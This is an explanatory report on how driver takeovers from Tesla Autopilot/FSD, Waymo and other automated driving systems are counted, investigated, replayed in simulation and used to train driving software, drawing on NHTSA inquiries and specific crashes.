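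Differences between conditions in the same experiment are more trustworthy, because every driver faces the same staged hazard. The best-supported difference is that drivers act later when they expect the car to act. It appears both on a test track and in the cruise-control experiment, with different hazards and systems. How much later they act on real roads is unknown. Crashes with assistance systems engaged involve real danger and drivers who have used their cars for months, and investigators have reconstructed some of them second by second.

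## Crashes that follow a takeover by seconds

A carmaker can often tell from a crashed car's data whether the assistance system was on at impact. If it was off, the company may say that a human was driving, which can be true but explain very little about the crash. In the earlier worked example, the driver who takes a full second to react brakes for 1.3 seconds before hitting the stopped vehicle. The system is off throughout the braking, but the driver is dealing with a situation the software created.

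The system may also be off because it shut itself down or because the driver switched it off by accident. The driver may also have cancelled it on purpose, driven on for half a minute and then made an unrelated mistake. To tell these crashes apart, investigators need a record of the seconds before impact, including when the hazard came into view and how the driver and the software each responded.

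### How attribution windows work

An *attribution window* is the number of seconds before impact within which automation must have been active for a crash to count against it. Anyone counting crashes has to choose one, because counting only crashes with the system on at impact would leave out those in which the driver took over too late.

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires a manufacturer to report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The crash must also have involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The manufacturer has five days to report after it learns of the crash. "Engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on.

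The 30-second rule was still in force in May 2026, when NHTSA asked to keep collecting the reports for three more years (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, 2026), but the list of outcomes that make a crash reportable has changed. Under the original order, a Level 2 crash was reportable if a vehicle needed towing (NHTSA, 2022). Since June 2025, towing alone triggers a report only for cars with automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). A fall in Level 2 reports after that date could therefore come from the new rule rather than from safer driving.

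Tesla uses a shorter window for its own statistics on Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports that, under definitions published in November 2025, Tesla counts a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla said that this captures crashes in which the driver disengages, or the system aborts, shortly before impact. The rule is missing from a March 2026 version of Tesla's explanation of how it calculates the US average, so the current wording is uncertain, although nothing in that text suggests a different window.

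The table applies the two rules to a driver who takes over at 20 m/s and hits a stationary object. For simplicity, it assumes the driver does not slow down before the crash.

| Takeover before impact | Distance left | Braking that would have stopped the car | System on at impact | Tesla's 5-second window | NHTSA's 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | 10 m/s² | No | Counted | Reportable |
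| 4 seconds | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² | No | Counted | Reportable |
| 8 seconds | 160 m | 1.25 m/s² | No | Not counted | Reportable |

Both rules also depend on the outcome. Tesla counts a "major collision" only if an airbag or another single-use restraint deployed.

The driver who took over 1 second before impact could not have stopped, because the brakes in the worked example provide at most 7 m/s². The driver who had 4 seconds could have stopped with moderate braking. Tesla's and NHTSA's rules treat the two crashes alike because they depend on how long before impact the driver took over, not on whether the driver could still have avoided the crash. The crash 8 seconds after takeover would usually be the human's fault, but if the software had turned the wrong way into a one-way street, the driver might still be trying to get out 8 seconds later.

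The logged time between takeover and impact can overstate how much room the driver had, because braking delays the impact. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 m/s when their drivers take over, and both logs show the car hitting a barrier 4 seconds later. The first driver never brakes, so the barrier was 120 m away at takeover. The second brakes at 5 m/s² throughout, so the barrier was only 80 m away, which is a time to collision (TTC) of 2.7 seconds at the initial speed.

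A longer window catches more of the crashes that the software helped to cause, but also more that have nothing to do with it. Under a 30-second window, NHTSA would receive a report about someone who left the motorway, switched the system off and hit a cyclist 25 seconds later. That is acceptable for NHTSA, which is looking for crashes that deserve a closer look. But including such crashes would be a poor way to calculate a crash rate, so Tesla has a reasonable case for using a shorter window.

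### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

The most detailed public analysis of the last seconds before such crashes comes from EA22-002, NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The inquiry grew out of an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes.

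NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviewed 16 of these collisions. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. A count that included only crashes with Autopilot on at impact could have missed many of these.

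When NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them for reasons such as the other vehicle being at fault, Autopilot not being in use, or there being too little data. The remaining 467 fall into three categories.

| Category | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the impact |
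| Loss of grip | 145 | The car slid out of its lane on a wet or otherwise slippery road |
| Inadvertent steering override | 111 | The driver's steering switched Autosteer off, and the car left the road |

The frontal collisions included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also shows that 75 of the 489 excluded crashes involved an early version of FSD. The findings are therefore about Autopilot and may not apply to FSD.

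For 109 frontal collisions, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for 5 seconds or more in 59 of them, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and for less than 2 seconds in 8. A driver travelling at 20 m/s who starts braking 5 seconds away from a stationary obstacle can stop in time with a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s².

Few of these drivers used the time they had to respond. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. So takeovers several seconds before impact were uncommon in this group. The sample leaves out drivers who avoided a crash by braking in time, so it cannot show how often people supervising Autopilot react late.

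NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not engaged enough and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them engaged. The conclusion about warnings has strong support, since nine of the eleven drivers in the emergency-scene crashes got no attention alert until the final minute. The conclusion about engagement is harder to establish from pedal and steering data alone, because those data cannot distinguish a distracted driver from one who watched the obstacle and expected the car to brake, as some drivers did on Volvo's test track.

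Disengagement seems to have led to the 111 steering crashes. NHTSA studied 55 of them in detail. In each, the driver appeared to have turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed with nobody steering, and 43 of the 55 crashed within 5 seconds. A disengagement log would record the driver taking over the steering, even though the driver may have thought the car was still steering. NHTSA partly blamed the design. Autosteer resisted the driver's input and then switched off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver steered and then resumed.

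Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and reduce this confusion. On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla makes its fullest case for FSD in *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators. *Article 39* compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In North America in 2025, the rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower with FSD, depending on the type of road. Tesla concedes that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results show an association but do not prove cause.

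The steering crashes in EA22-002 give a rough idea of how much the choice of window could matter. If 43 of the 55 happened within 5 seconds and the other 12 between 5 and 30 seconds, a 30-second window would add 28% to the count. The same increase in FSD's major collisions would shrink its 40% advantage to about 23%, and its 69% advantage to about 60%. This estimate applies a ratio from a different system and a single type of crash, and assumes that Tesla used its five-second rule in the European file. Even so, the window alone probably doesn't explain FSD's lower rate. Uncontrolled differences in where and when people use FSD could matter more.

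Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is weaker. Tesla calculates the US average by dividing national mileage by an official estimate of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. It counts its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. Cars often need towing when no airbag has gone off, so the national figure probably includes milder crashes, which would make Tesla look safer by comparison. Tesla says its assumptions may raise or lower the US figure. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that the claims have so many flaws that "we can conclude nothing useful". That is a fair judgment of the national comparison but too harsh on the comparison among Teslas, which at least uses the same sensors for both groups.

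Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA found in EA22-002 that the company mostly receives data when a restraint deploys, and then only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment. NHTSA's reviewers found crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no data from the car. Crashes the manufacturer doesn't learn about are missing from the federal reports, however long the window is.

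### Later inquiries into Full Self-Driving

The first of NHTSA's two broad inquiries into FSD, from 2024, concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system failed to alert the driver to take control. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The inquiry covers 3.2 million cars.

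The second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD breaking traffic laws. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, reports 58 incidents, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*, from the electric-car news site Electrek, reports 80 violations, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Over the past decade, NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations of individual crashes involving FSD or Tesla's older systems.

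None of these totals shows whether the drivers had time to intervene. To find out, NHTSA would need a measurement like the one it made for Autopilot, comparing when the error became visible with the driver's first input. When FSD runs a red light, the measurement could start when an attentive driver would have noticed that the car wasn't slowing.

Fog makes it harder to judge whether the driver had time to respond. If a car is traveling at 30 m/s and the driver can see only 60 m ahead, a stopped vehicle comes into view 2 seconds before impact. Stopping in time would take 7.5 m/s² of braking even with no reaction time, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Measured from the moment the vehicle appeared, the driver had no chance. But the fog itself may have been visible for several minutes, during which the driver could have slowed down or switched the system off. Whether the driver "had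 time" therefore depends on whether the measurement starts when the fog became visible or when the vehicle did, and a manufacturer and an injured person would choose differently.

### Five crashes

On August 18, 2025, Justine Saint Amour's Cybertruck reached a split in a Houston overpass. The road curved right, but the car went straight on through traffic cones and hit a concrete barrier. Elon Musk later posted that the logs showed she had disengaged the system four seconds before the crash. Her lawyer agrees that she disengaged it, but says she did so because the car was failing to take the curve, and that it was too late. According to Gizmodo's summary, her lawsuit makes the same claim.

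Electrek argues that four seconds was not enough to correct the car's course, but the interval alone can't settle that. If the car was doing 27 m/s (60 mph) and kept that speed, the barrier was 107 m away at takeover, and braking at 3.4 m/s² would have stopped the car within that distance. If she was already braking, the barrier was closer. Settling the dispute requires the speed, brake and steering records for those seconds, and the path the software was planning when she took over. No investigator has ruled on the cause. The four seconds Musk gave also fall within the window Tesla uses to count FSD collisions, so Tesla's rule counts this crash as one if the airbags deployed and FSD was the system in use.

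Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division and trained its safety drivers, crashed his Tesla Model X on a residential street with his children in the back. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem*, which draws on his essay in The Atlantic, reports that the car was turning under FSD when the wheel jerked and the car slowed without warning. His hands were already on the wheel, and he grabbed it but could not recover before the car hit a concrete wall. Carscoops reports that the whole sequence took seconds.

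Krikorian writes that the logs recorded him turning the wheel. That doesn't establish whether he was correcting a bad path, overcorrecting, or interrupting a recovery that the software had begun. Telling these apart would require the steering angle the software requested, the force he applied and the position of the car, all recorded on the same clock. The only public account is his own, and although it is careful and he has unusual expertise, no agency has ruled on the event.

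In Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to TechSpot, the driver, Michael Butler, told officials that FSD was on and that he had "passed out" while changing the music. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that Butler had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

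According to court records reported by Electrek, Butler had earlier pressed the accelerator at a stop sign, which carried the car through the junction. FSD then signalled left and began to steer left, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. When Butler pressed the accelerator again, the wheel began turning right and the car headed for the house. The data show no braking in the final minute. Butler faces a manslaughter charge, KPRC (2026) reports.

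The accelerator record is strong evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but it does not show why Butler pressed the pedal or whether he was conscious. The published accounts also do not establish who or what turned the wheel to the right. Medical evidence and steering data could help answer these questions. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) states that the accelerator disabled FSD, but the NTSB says only that the driver overrode it, which leaves open whether FSD was still active at impact.

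That difference could change how Tesla counts the crash. According to the court records, the accelerator reached 100% "within six seconds", but it is unclear from them when the six seconds began. If pressing the pedal switched FSD off more than 5 seconds before impact, the crash falls outside Tesla's window. If FSD was still steering, Tesla counts it as an FSD crash, even though the driver controlled the speed. NHTSA's 30-second rule covers the crash in both cases.

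Pony.ai's car had no driver when it crashed in October 2021, as described earlier. The self-driving system was off when the car hit the street sign because it had shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before. The timestamp shows that the shutdown came before the crash, but only the software's own records could explain why it happened, and they revealed the rounding error.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is the oldest of the five and the one for which investigators had the fullest record. The test car's sensors detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the safety driver looked up with less than a second left, according to figures from Krikorian's essay, repeated by Electrek. A car 5.6 seconds from impact at 20 m/s could stop in time by braking at only 1.8 m/s². A log of the driver's inputs would have shown at most a last-moment reaction. Investigators could tell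 from the sensor data that the software had several seconds to act, and from video that the driver was not watching the road. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the driver's distraction by her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety practices.

### Blacked-out crash reports

The public rarely sees crash records as complete as those from Tempe. For most crashes involving driver assistance, it has only the reports that manufacturers file under NHTSA's order. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential as business information: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

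Tesla claims confidentiality for all three on virtually every report, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek says Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and finds that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Electrek openly campaigns against Tesla's practice, but the reports are public and anyone can check the count. Tesla's redaction of 99.9% of its narratives is hard to reconcile with the order, which tells companies to limit confidentiality requests to specific protectable information.

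A company would give the time of the driver's takeover in the narrative. Without the narrative, a reader knows only that the system was "engaged", which under the order can mean that it was driving at impact, that the driver switched it off 25 seconds earlier, or that the driver tried to switch it on and failed. People outside Tesla and NHTSA can't sort these crashes into takeovers at 1, 4 and 8 seconds, or recount them using a different time window. Because the software version is also missing, they can't check whether an update made late takeovers more common.

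Electrek has tried to recover some of the detail by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, month, time and speed, with local news about fatal crashes. Its list had nine matches in mid-October 2026. The method can show that a driver-assistance system was involved in a crash that police had described as ordinary, but not what the system was doing.

In one match, a Model 3 left the road at 104 mph in Clute, Texas. Police mentioned a possible medical episode. The speed might mean that the driver was pressing the accelerator, as in Katy, but the public report doesn't include this. In another, a lorry hit the back of a Model 3 that had stopped in a live lane of a Florida motorway. Tesla's system brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver ignores its warnings for long enough, which could explain why it had stopped. The software could also have braked needlessly, or the driver could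 have chosen to stop.

Reports on cars meant to drive themselves have the same gaps. Fortune (2026) lists five crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, including one in which a car driving straight ahead hit a fixed object at 17 mph, and notes that little else is known about them. Readers can't tell whether anyone tried to intervene.

NHTSA can see the full narratives and ask for video and logs. In EA22-002 it still classed 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate, and had to rely on Tesla's narratives for many of the later ones. Complete logs would show when the driver acted and how much room was left, but not what the software would have done if the driver had waited. Engineers try to estimate that by replaying the event in simulation.

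## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

A *counterfactual simulation* estimates what would have happened if the human had not taken over. It uses the recorded drive up to the takeover and simulates the seconds after it. For the driver who brakes 3 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle, it would estimate whether the software would have braked a second later and stopped in time.

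Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, was using the method by 2016. In one reporting period, its drivers took control 69 times for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2016). Google concluded from replays that 13 of those takeovers had prevented contact with another object. Waymo's 2020 paper by Schwall and colleagues, the first detailed public account, explains the procedure and lists every real and simulated contact over millions of miles.

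### The steps of a replay

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and with the recorded sensor data. The driving software runs as if nobody had touched the controls, and the simulator calculates how the car would have moved.
2. A check looks for any moment when the simulated car overlaps with another road user. At this stage everyone else follows the path they took in reality.
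3. If there is an overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other person's recorded path. The model gives that person a response time and a limit on how hard they can brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity from what was hit, the impact speed and the angle.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the third step with a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing, and the car behind follows its recorded path and hits it. A real driver would probably have braked, and the model estimates whether they would have done so in time.

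### Waymo's results

The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Waymo graded each contact on an industry scale from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible.

| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
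| S1, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The cars had 20 real contacts. Waymo counted two of them as simulated because they followed a takeover and the replay predicted a somewhat worse collision had the driver not taken over.

These results give a rough value for *m*, the share of crashes that operators fail to prevent. Excluding the one driverless collision, the supervised cars had 19 real contacts, and Waymo estimates that the software alone would have had 46, so the operators failed to prevent about 41%. The share is this high partly because most of the real contacts were rear-end collisions in which another driver hit the Waymo, which the operator could do little to prevent. The figure also includes contacts as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, so it should not be applied to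 serious crashes.

Nearly all the events involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. In four of the simulated contacts, another driver tried to pass the Waymo on the right as it slowed to turn right with its indicator on. The operator took over each time, and in the simulation the software turned into the passing car. The other drivers were driving badly, but these four events are obvious candidates for a software change.

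More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. With 29 simulated contacts, that implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. The share that led to simulated contact was far higher in Google's earlier data, 13 in 69, because Google counted only takeovers for safety reasons, while Waymo's paper counts every switch to manual driving. Contacts are so rare that if the simulations missed just one per thousand disengagements, the operators would have prevented about twice as many as Waymo reported.

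When a replay shows the software behaving badly, Waymo's engineers use the event to develop and test a fix, and add it to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. For the published count, they simulated each takeover with the software version that was in the car at the time. Newer software would probably do better on those events than on new ones, because engineers had already learned from the 2019 takeovers when they wrote it.

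A library scene also begins wherever the old software had brought the car. A newer version might have slowed down 100 m earlier and never reached that position. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a way to measure how thoroughly simulated tests cover possible situations, and it separates failures specific to one driving system from dangerous conditions that may carry over to others.

### How 0.2 seconds changes the answer

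In the earlier worked example, the software brakes at 5 m/s² from 40 m and just stops the car, so a takeover is unneeded. Now suppose the simulated software reacts 0.2 seconds later. At 20 m/s the car covers another 4 m, starts braking at 36 m, and hits the vehicle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 36) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s

or about 23 km/h. The same takeover now counts as having prevented a crash. Other small errors have similar effects.

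| Error in the simulation | Braking starts at | Deceleration | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0 |
| Obstacle placed 1 m too close | 39 m | 5 m/s² | 3.2 m/s |
| Software 0.1 s too slow | 38 m | 5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s |
| Software 0.2 s too slow | 36 m | 5 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |
| Brakes 10% too weak | 40 m | 4.5 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |

Impact speed rises so quickly because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. A car braking at 5 m/s² is still moving at 6.3 m/s when it is 4 m from its stopping point.

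In practice the software might detect that it was late and brake harder. To stop from 36 m away, it would need to brake at 5.6 m/s², and the brakes can deliver 7 m/s². A simulator can capture this only if it reruns the software at every step instead of repeating its first braking plan. Even then, small errors can decide the outcome if braking starts late enough. If the software waited until the last possible moment to brake fully, a further delay of 0.2 seconds would cause an impact at about 7.5 m/s.

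The severity estimate also depends on what the car hits. Waymo expects a frontal airbag to deploy when a vehicle's speed changes by about 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the impact. If the car hits a stopped vehicle of the same mass at 6.3 m/s and the two move off together, each changes speed by about 3.2 m/s, which is below that threshold. If it hits a concrete wall instead, its speed changes by the full 6.3 m/s, which is above the threshold.

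The software's reaction time varies because the onboard computer takes longer at some moments than at others. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo handles this in its tests of emergency manoeuvres. The simulator gives each software module the 95th percentile of the processing times measured on the road, so the simulated car usually reacts later than a real one would. This is a sensible precaution when a company is deciding whether to remove the driver, but using it to judge takeovers would classify too many borderline ones as necessary.

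It would be better to run each replay many times with a realistic range of delays and report how often the car hits something. In the example, if braking were equally likely to start at any moment from 0.2 seconds early to 0.2 seconds late, about half the runs would end in a collision. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to outcomes as a future improvement, but their published results use one fixed human response for each situation.

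### When other road users should have reacted

Replaying other people's recorded movements can create collisions that would not have happened, as with the car behind at the crosswalk. It can also hide collisions. Suppose a driver brakes gently 3 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle, and the driver behind responds by slowing down. The software would have braked a second later and harder. In the replay, the car behind slows before the simulated car does, so the two never overlap. Waymo's procedure uses the human model only when it finds an overlap, so it would not test whether the driver behind could have coped with the later, harder braking.

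Replaying other vehicles' recorded paths can also produce many collisions that real drivers might have avoided. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenes for *ReactSim-Bench* from recorded driving, changing what the automated car did, such as making it turn another way or stop. When all the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths, at least one of them hit the car in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers chose scenes likely to cause conflict, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary takeover replays produce this error.

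The researchers then let six learned models of traffic control the other vehicles. The average number of vehicles that hit the car through their own fault fell from 0.98 per scene to about 0.14 with the four best models, and to 0.62 with the worst. They had checked the scenes by hand, aiming to keep only conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid, so even the best models caused about one avoidable collision in every seven scenes. In a replay, each of these collisions would make a takeover look necessary.

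Replaying a drive without the takeover requires simulated traffic that responds plausibly when the automated car does something new, and a model that closely imitates recorded traffic may not do this well. One model's predicted paths strayed an average of 2.5 m from the recordings, compared with 1.9 m for another, but the first model caused less than a quarter as many collisions with the car. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers disagree on whether a realistic simulation should match the statistics of real traffic or respond plausibly to new behavior by the automated car.

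Some researchers still prefer plain replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its software among reactive vehicles but tests it among recorded ones, because a collision with a reactive vehicle could be the fault of either the software or the traffic model. *DriveE2E* (2025) also tests among recorded vehicles and lists their lack of reaction as a limitation. Plain replay is reasonable for comparing two versions of the software under identical conditions, but poor for judging a takeover once the simulated car has moved far from the real car's path.

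For some events, the result depends on an analyst's judgement about how a particular person would have reacted. In one of Waymo's five simulated contacts in which an airbag deployed, the other car was driving the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo stopped completely and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted. That's plausible, but if the driver had swerved in time, the collision would not have been counted.

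### Sensor data from places the car never went

If a driver swerves into the next lane to avoid a stopped van, the cameras record the van from that lane. The software would have stayed in the original lane, where the cameras would have recorded a different view. The simulator has to generate that view because modern driving software chooses its actions from sensor data.

One method reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the recording and renders it from where the car would have been. Waymo (2026) reports that the method fails when the simulated route differs too much from the real one, because the sensors never saw parts of the scene. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same driving software had different collision results depending on how the simulator drew the surrounding vehicles, and that incomplete reconstructions left their surfaces missing or distorted. An engineer could easily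 mistake a rendering error for an error by the driving software.

The other method uses a generative model to create whatever the sensors did not record. Waymo's version, the Waymo World Model, produces camera images and lidar (laser distance) measurements. Waymo describes using it, for example, to check whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Waymo presents impressive demonstrations but no figures on how often the simulated outcomes match real ones. NVIDIA promotes a similar model, OmniDreams, with the example of a car that turns right at a junction where the recorded car went straight.

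*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one that produced better-looking video was worse at following the commanded driving actions. Convincing images are therefore not enough to show that a simulation is reliable. The paper attributes the general problem to training data, which come mostly from ordinary human driving, so a model has little basis for predicting what follows an action that people rarely take.

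Takeovers widen this gap, because the data a company would use to train the simulator rarely include a supervised car continuing towards an obstacle with nobody braking.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for such models. The third requires the developer to state the conditions and the number of seconds for which the simulation is valid. The highest requires simulated results to correlate with results on real roads. They have applied only the lower levels so far, and they acknowledge that the real failure data required for the fourth level are scarce.

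### Why early takeovers are harder to replay

The simulator has to generate everything between the takeover and the moment the danger ends. In the worked example, the software starts braking at a TTC of 2 seconds and takes another 4 seconds to stop. The earlier the driver takes over, the longer the simulated stretch. If the simulated acceleration of another vehicle is off by a constant amount, the error in its position grows with the square of the time. The last column of the table assumes a constant acceleration error of 0.5 m/s², which is mild.

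| TTC at takeover | Time to simulate | Error in the other vehicle's position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 s | 4 m |
| 3 s | 5 s | 6 m |
| 4 s | 6 s | 9 m |
| 8 s | 10 s | 25 m |

An error of 1 m turned a safe stop into an impact at 3.2 m/s. With an error of 25 m, the simulator might not have the right vehicle in front of the car.

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts a simulation only one reaction time before the failure, because going further back could completely change what follows. This works for crashes that have already happened in simulation. After a takeover there is no crash to count back from, so the simulation has to start when the driver took over, which may be long before any crash would have happened. Replays are therefore most reliable for late takeovers and least reliable for precautionary ones.

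### Checking the simulator

Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo checks its simulator by recreating about 70 of its emergency scenarios on a test track with the same software, according to Kusano and colleagues. The obstacles are soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and the car stays in automated mode even if it hits one. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Waymo also ran all the simulated tests about ten times with identical software. In 95% of the comparisons, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group.

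This is much stronger evidence than a company's assurance that its simulator is realistic, but it has gaps. The simulator could match the total number of collisions while getting individual scenarios wrong, and a takeover replay has to be right about the individual case. The dummies do not react to the car, so the test cannot check the models of human behaviour. Repeated runs can also agree and still be wrong, since a simulator with a fixed 0.2-second error would make the same mistake every time. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says that neither simulation nor real driving is sufficient alone.

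Waymo wrote the driving software, the simulator and the models of human response, and its staff classified the results. Those models are proprietary. Outsiders can use the published diagrams of the most serious events to question an assumption, such as that the wrong-way driver was impaired, but they can't use them to look for contacts among the more than 29,000 disengagements where Waymo's replays showed none.

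An independent replay would need the exact software version, the raw sensor recording and an accurate model of the car's brakes and steering. A replay on a newer version would instead test whether the fault still exists. The sensor data that California's DMV can demand come without the software, and the public versions of Tesla's crash reports usually hide the version number.

Regulators could check a company's simulator without owning a copy. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, describes United Nations guidelines that recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions in which it was checked. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already combines virtual and physical tests. An assessor could do the same for takeovers by picking replays at random from all of them, including those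 the company had classed as harmless, and having the company stage them on a track with the original software.

Even when a replay cannot establish whether a takeover was necessary, developers can train the software on the recording of what the driver did next.

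## Training driving software on human interventions

A takeover can give developers three kinds of training data. The driver's actions afterwards demonstrate what to do in that situation. The software's driving just before the takeover is an example of what to avoid. Where the driver left the software alone, developers can treat its driving as acceptable. Only the demonstration directly records what the driver chose to do. Developers infer the other two labels from when the driver took over, so those labels can be wrong if the driver acted early or late.

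### Why copying human driving is not enough

*Imitation learning* trains software to copy recorded examples of skilled behaviour. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, engineers record a human driver's actions and the sensor data at each moment. They adjust a neural network until it produces the same actions from the same data.

Careful drivers rarely get into bad positions, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from one. If the software steers slightly wrong, the car ends up nearer the edge of the lane than the human ever drove. The software has little training data for that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

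Suppose a drive has 100 steps, and at each step the software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake. If it always recovers immediately, it will take 0.1 wrong steps on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average and nearly quadruples the second.

Interventions supply the missing examples because they begin in positions that the software's own mistakes produced. An earlier technique, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collected such data by choosing at random, with weighted odds, whether the human or the software controlled the car at each step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the controls feel delayed, so people overcorrect and the software learns from their overcorrections.

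### Three methods from 2018 to 2023

Kelly and colleagues proposed *human-gated* DAgger, in which the human decides when to take control:

1. Engineers train a first version of the software on ordinary human driving.
2. The software drives until the human judges the situation unsafe and takes over.
3. The human brings the car back to a safe position and returns control.
4. Engineers add the human's recovery driving to the training data, retrain the software and repeat.

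Kelly and colleagues trained software to steer a car between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They began with 10,000 recorded human actions and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. They then tested the software on a real car, with simulated obstacles, for 5,000 steps. With their method, the car had no collisions and never left the road. With behavioural cloning, it had one collision and left the road six times, and with ordinary DAgger, it had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for the differences to be statistically reliable.

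Human-gated DAgger does not train on the software's own driving, so a late takeover can't mislabel that driving. But the human still has to act in time, and Kelly and colleagues note that the method does not suit situations where people cannot quickly recognise danger and respond. This seriously limits its use in supervised cars, as the Volvo experiment showed.

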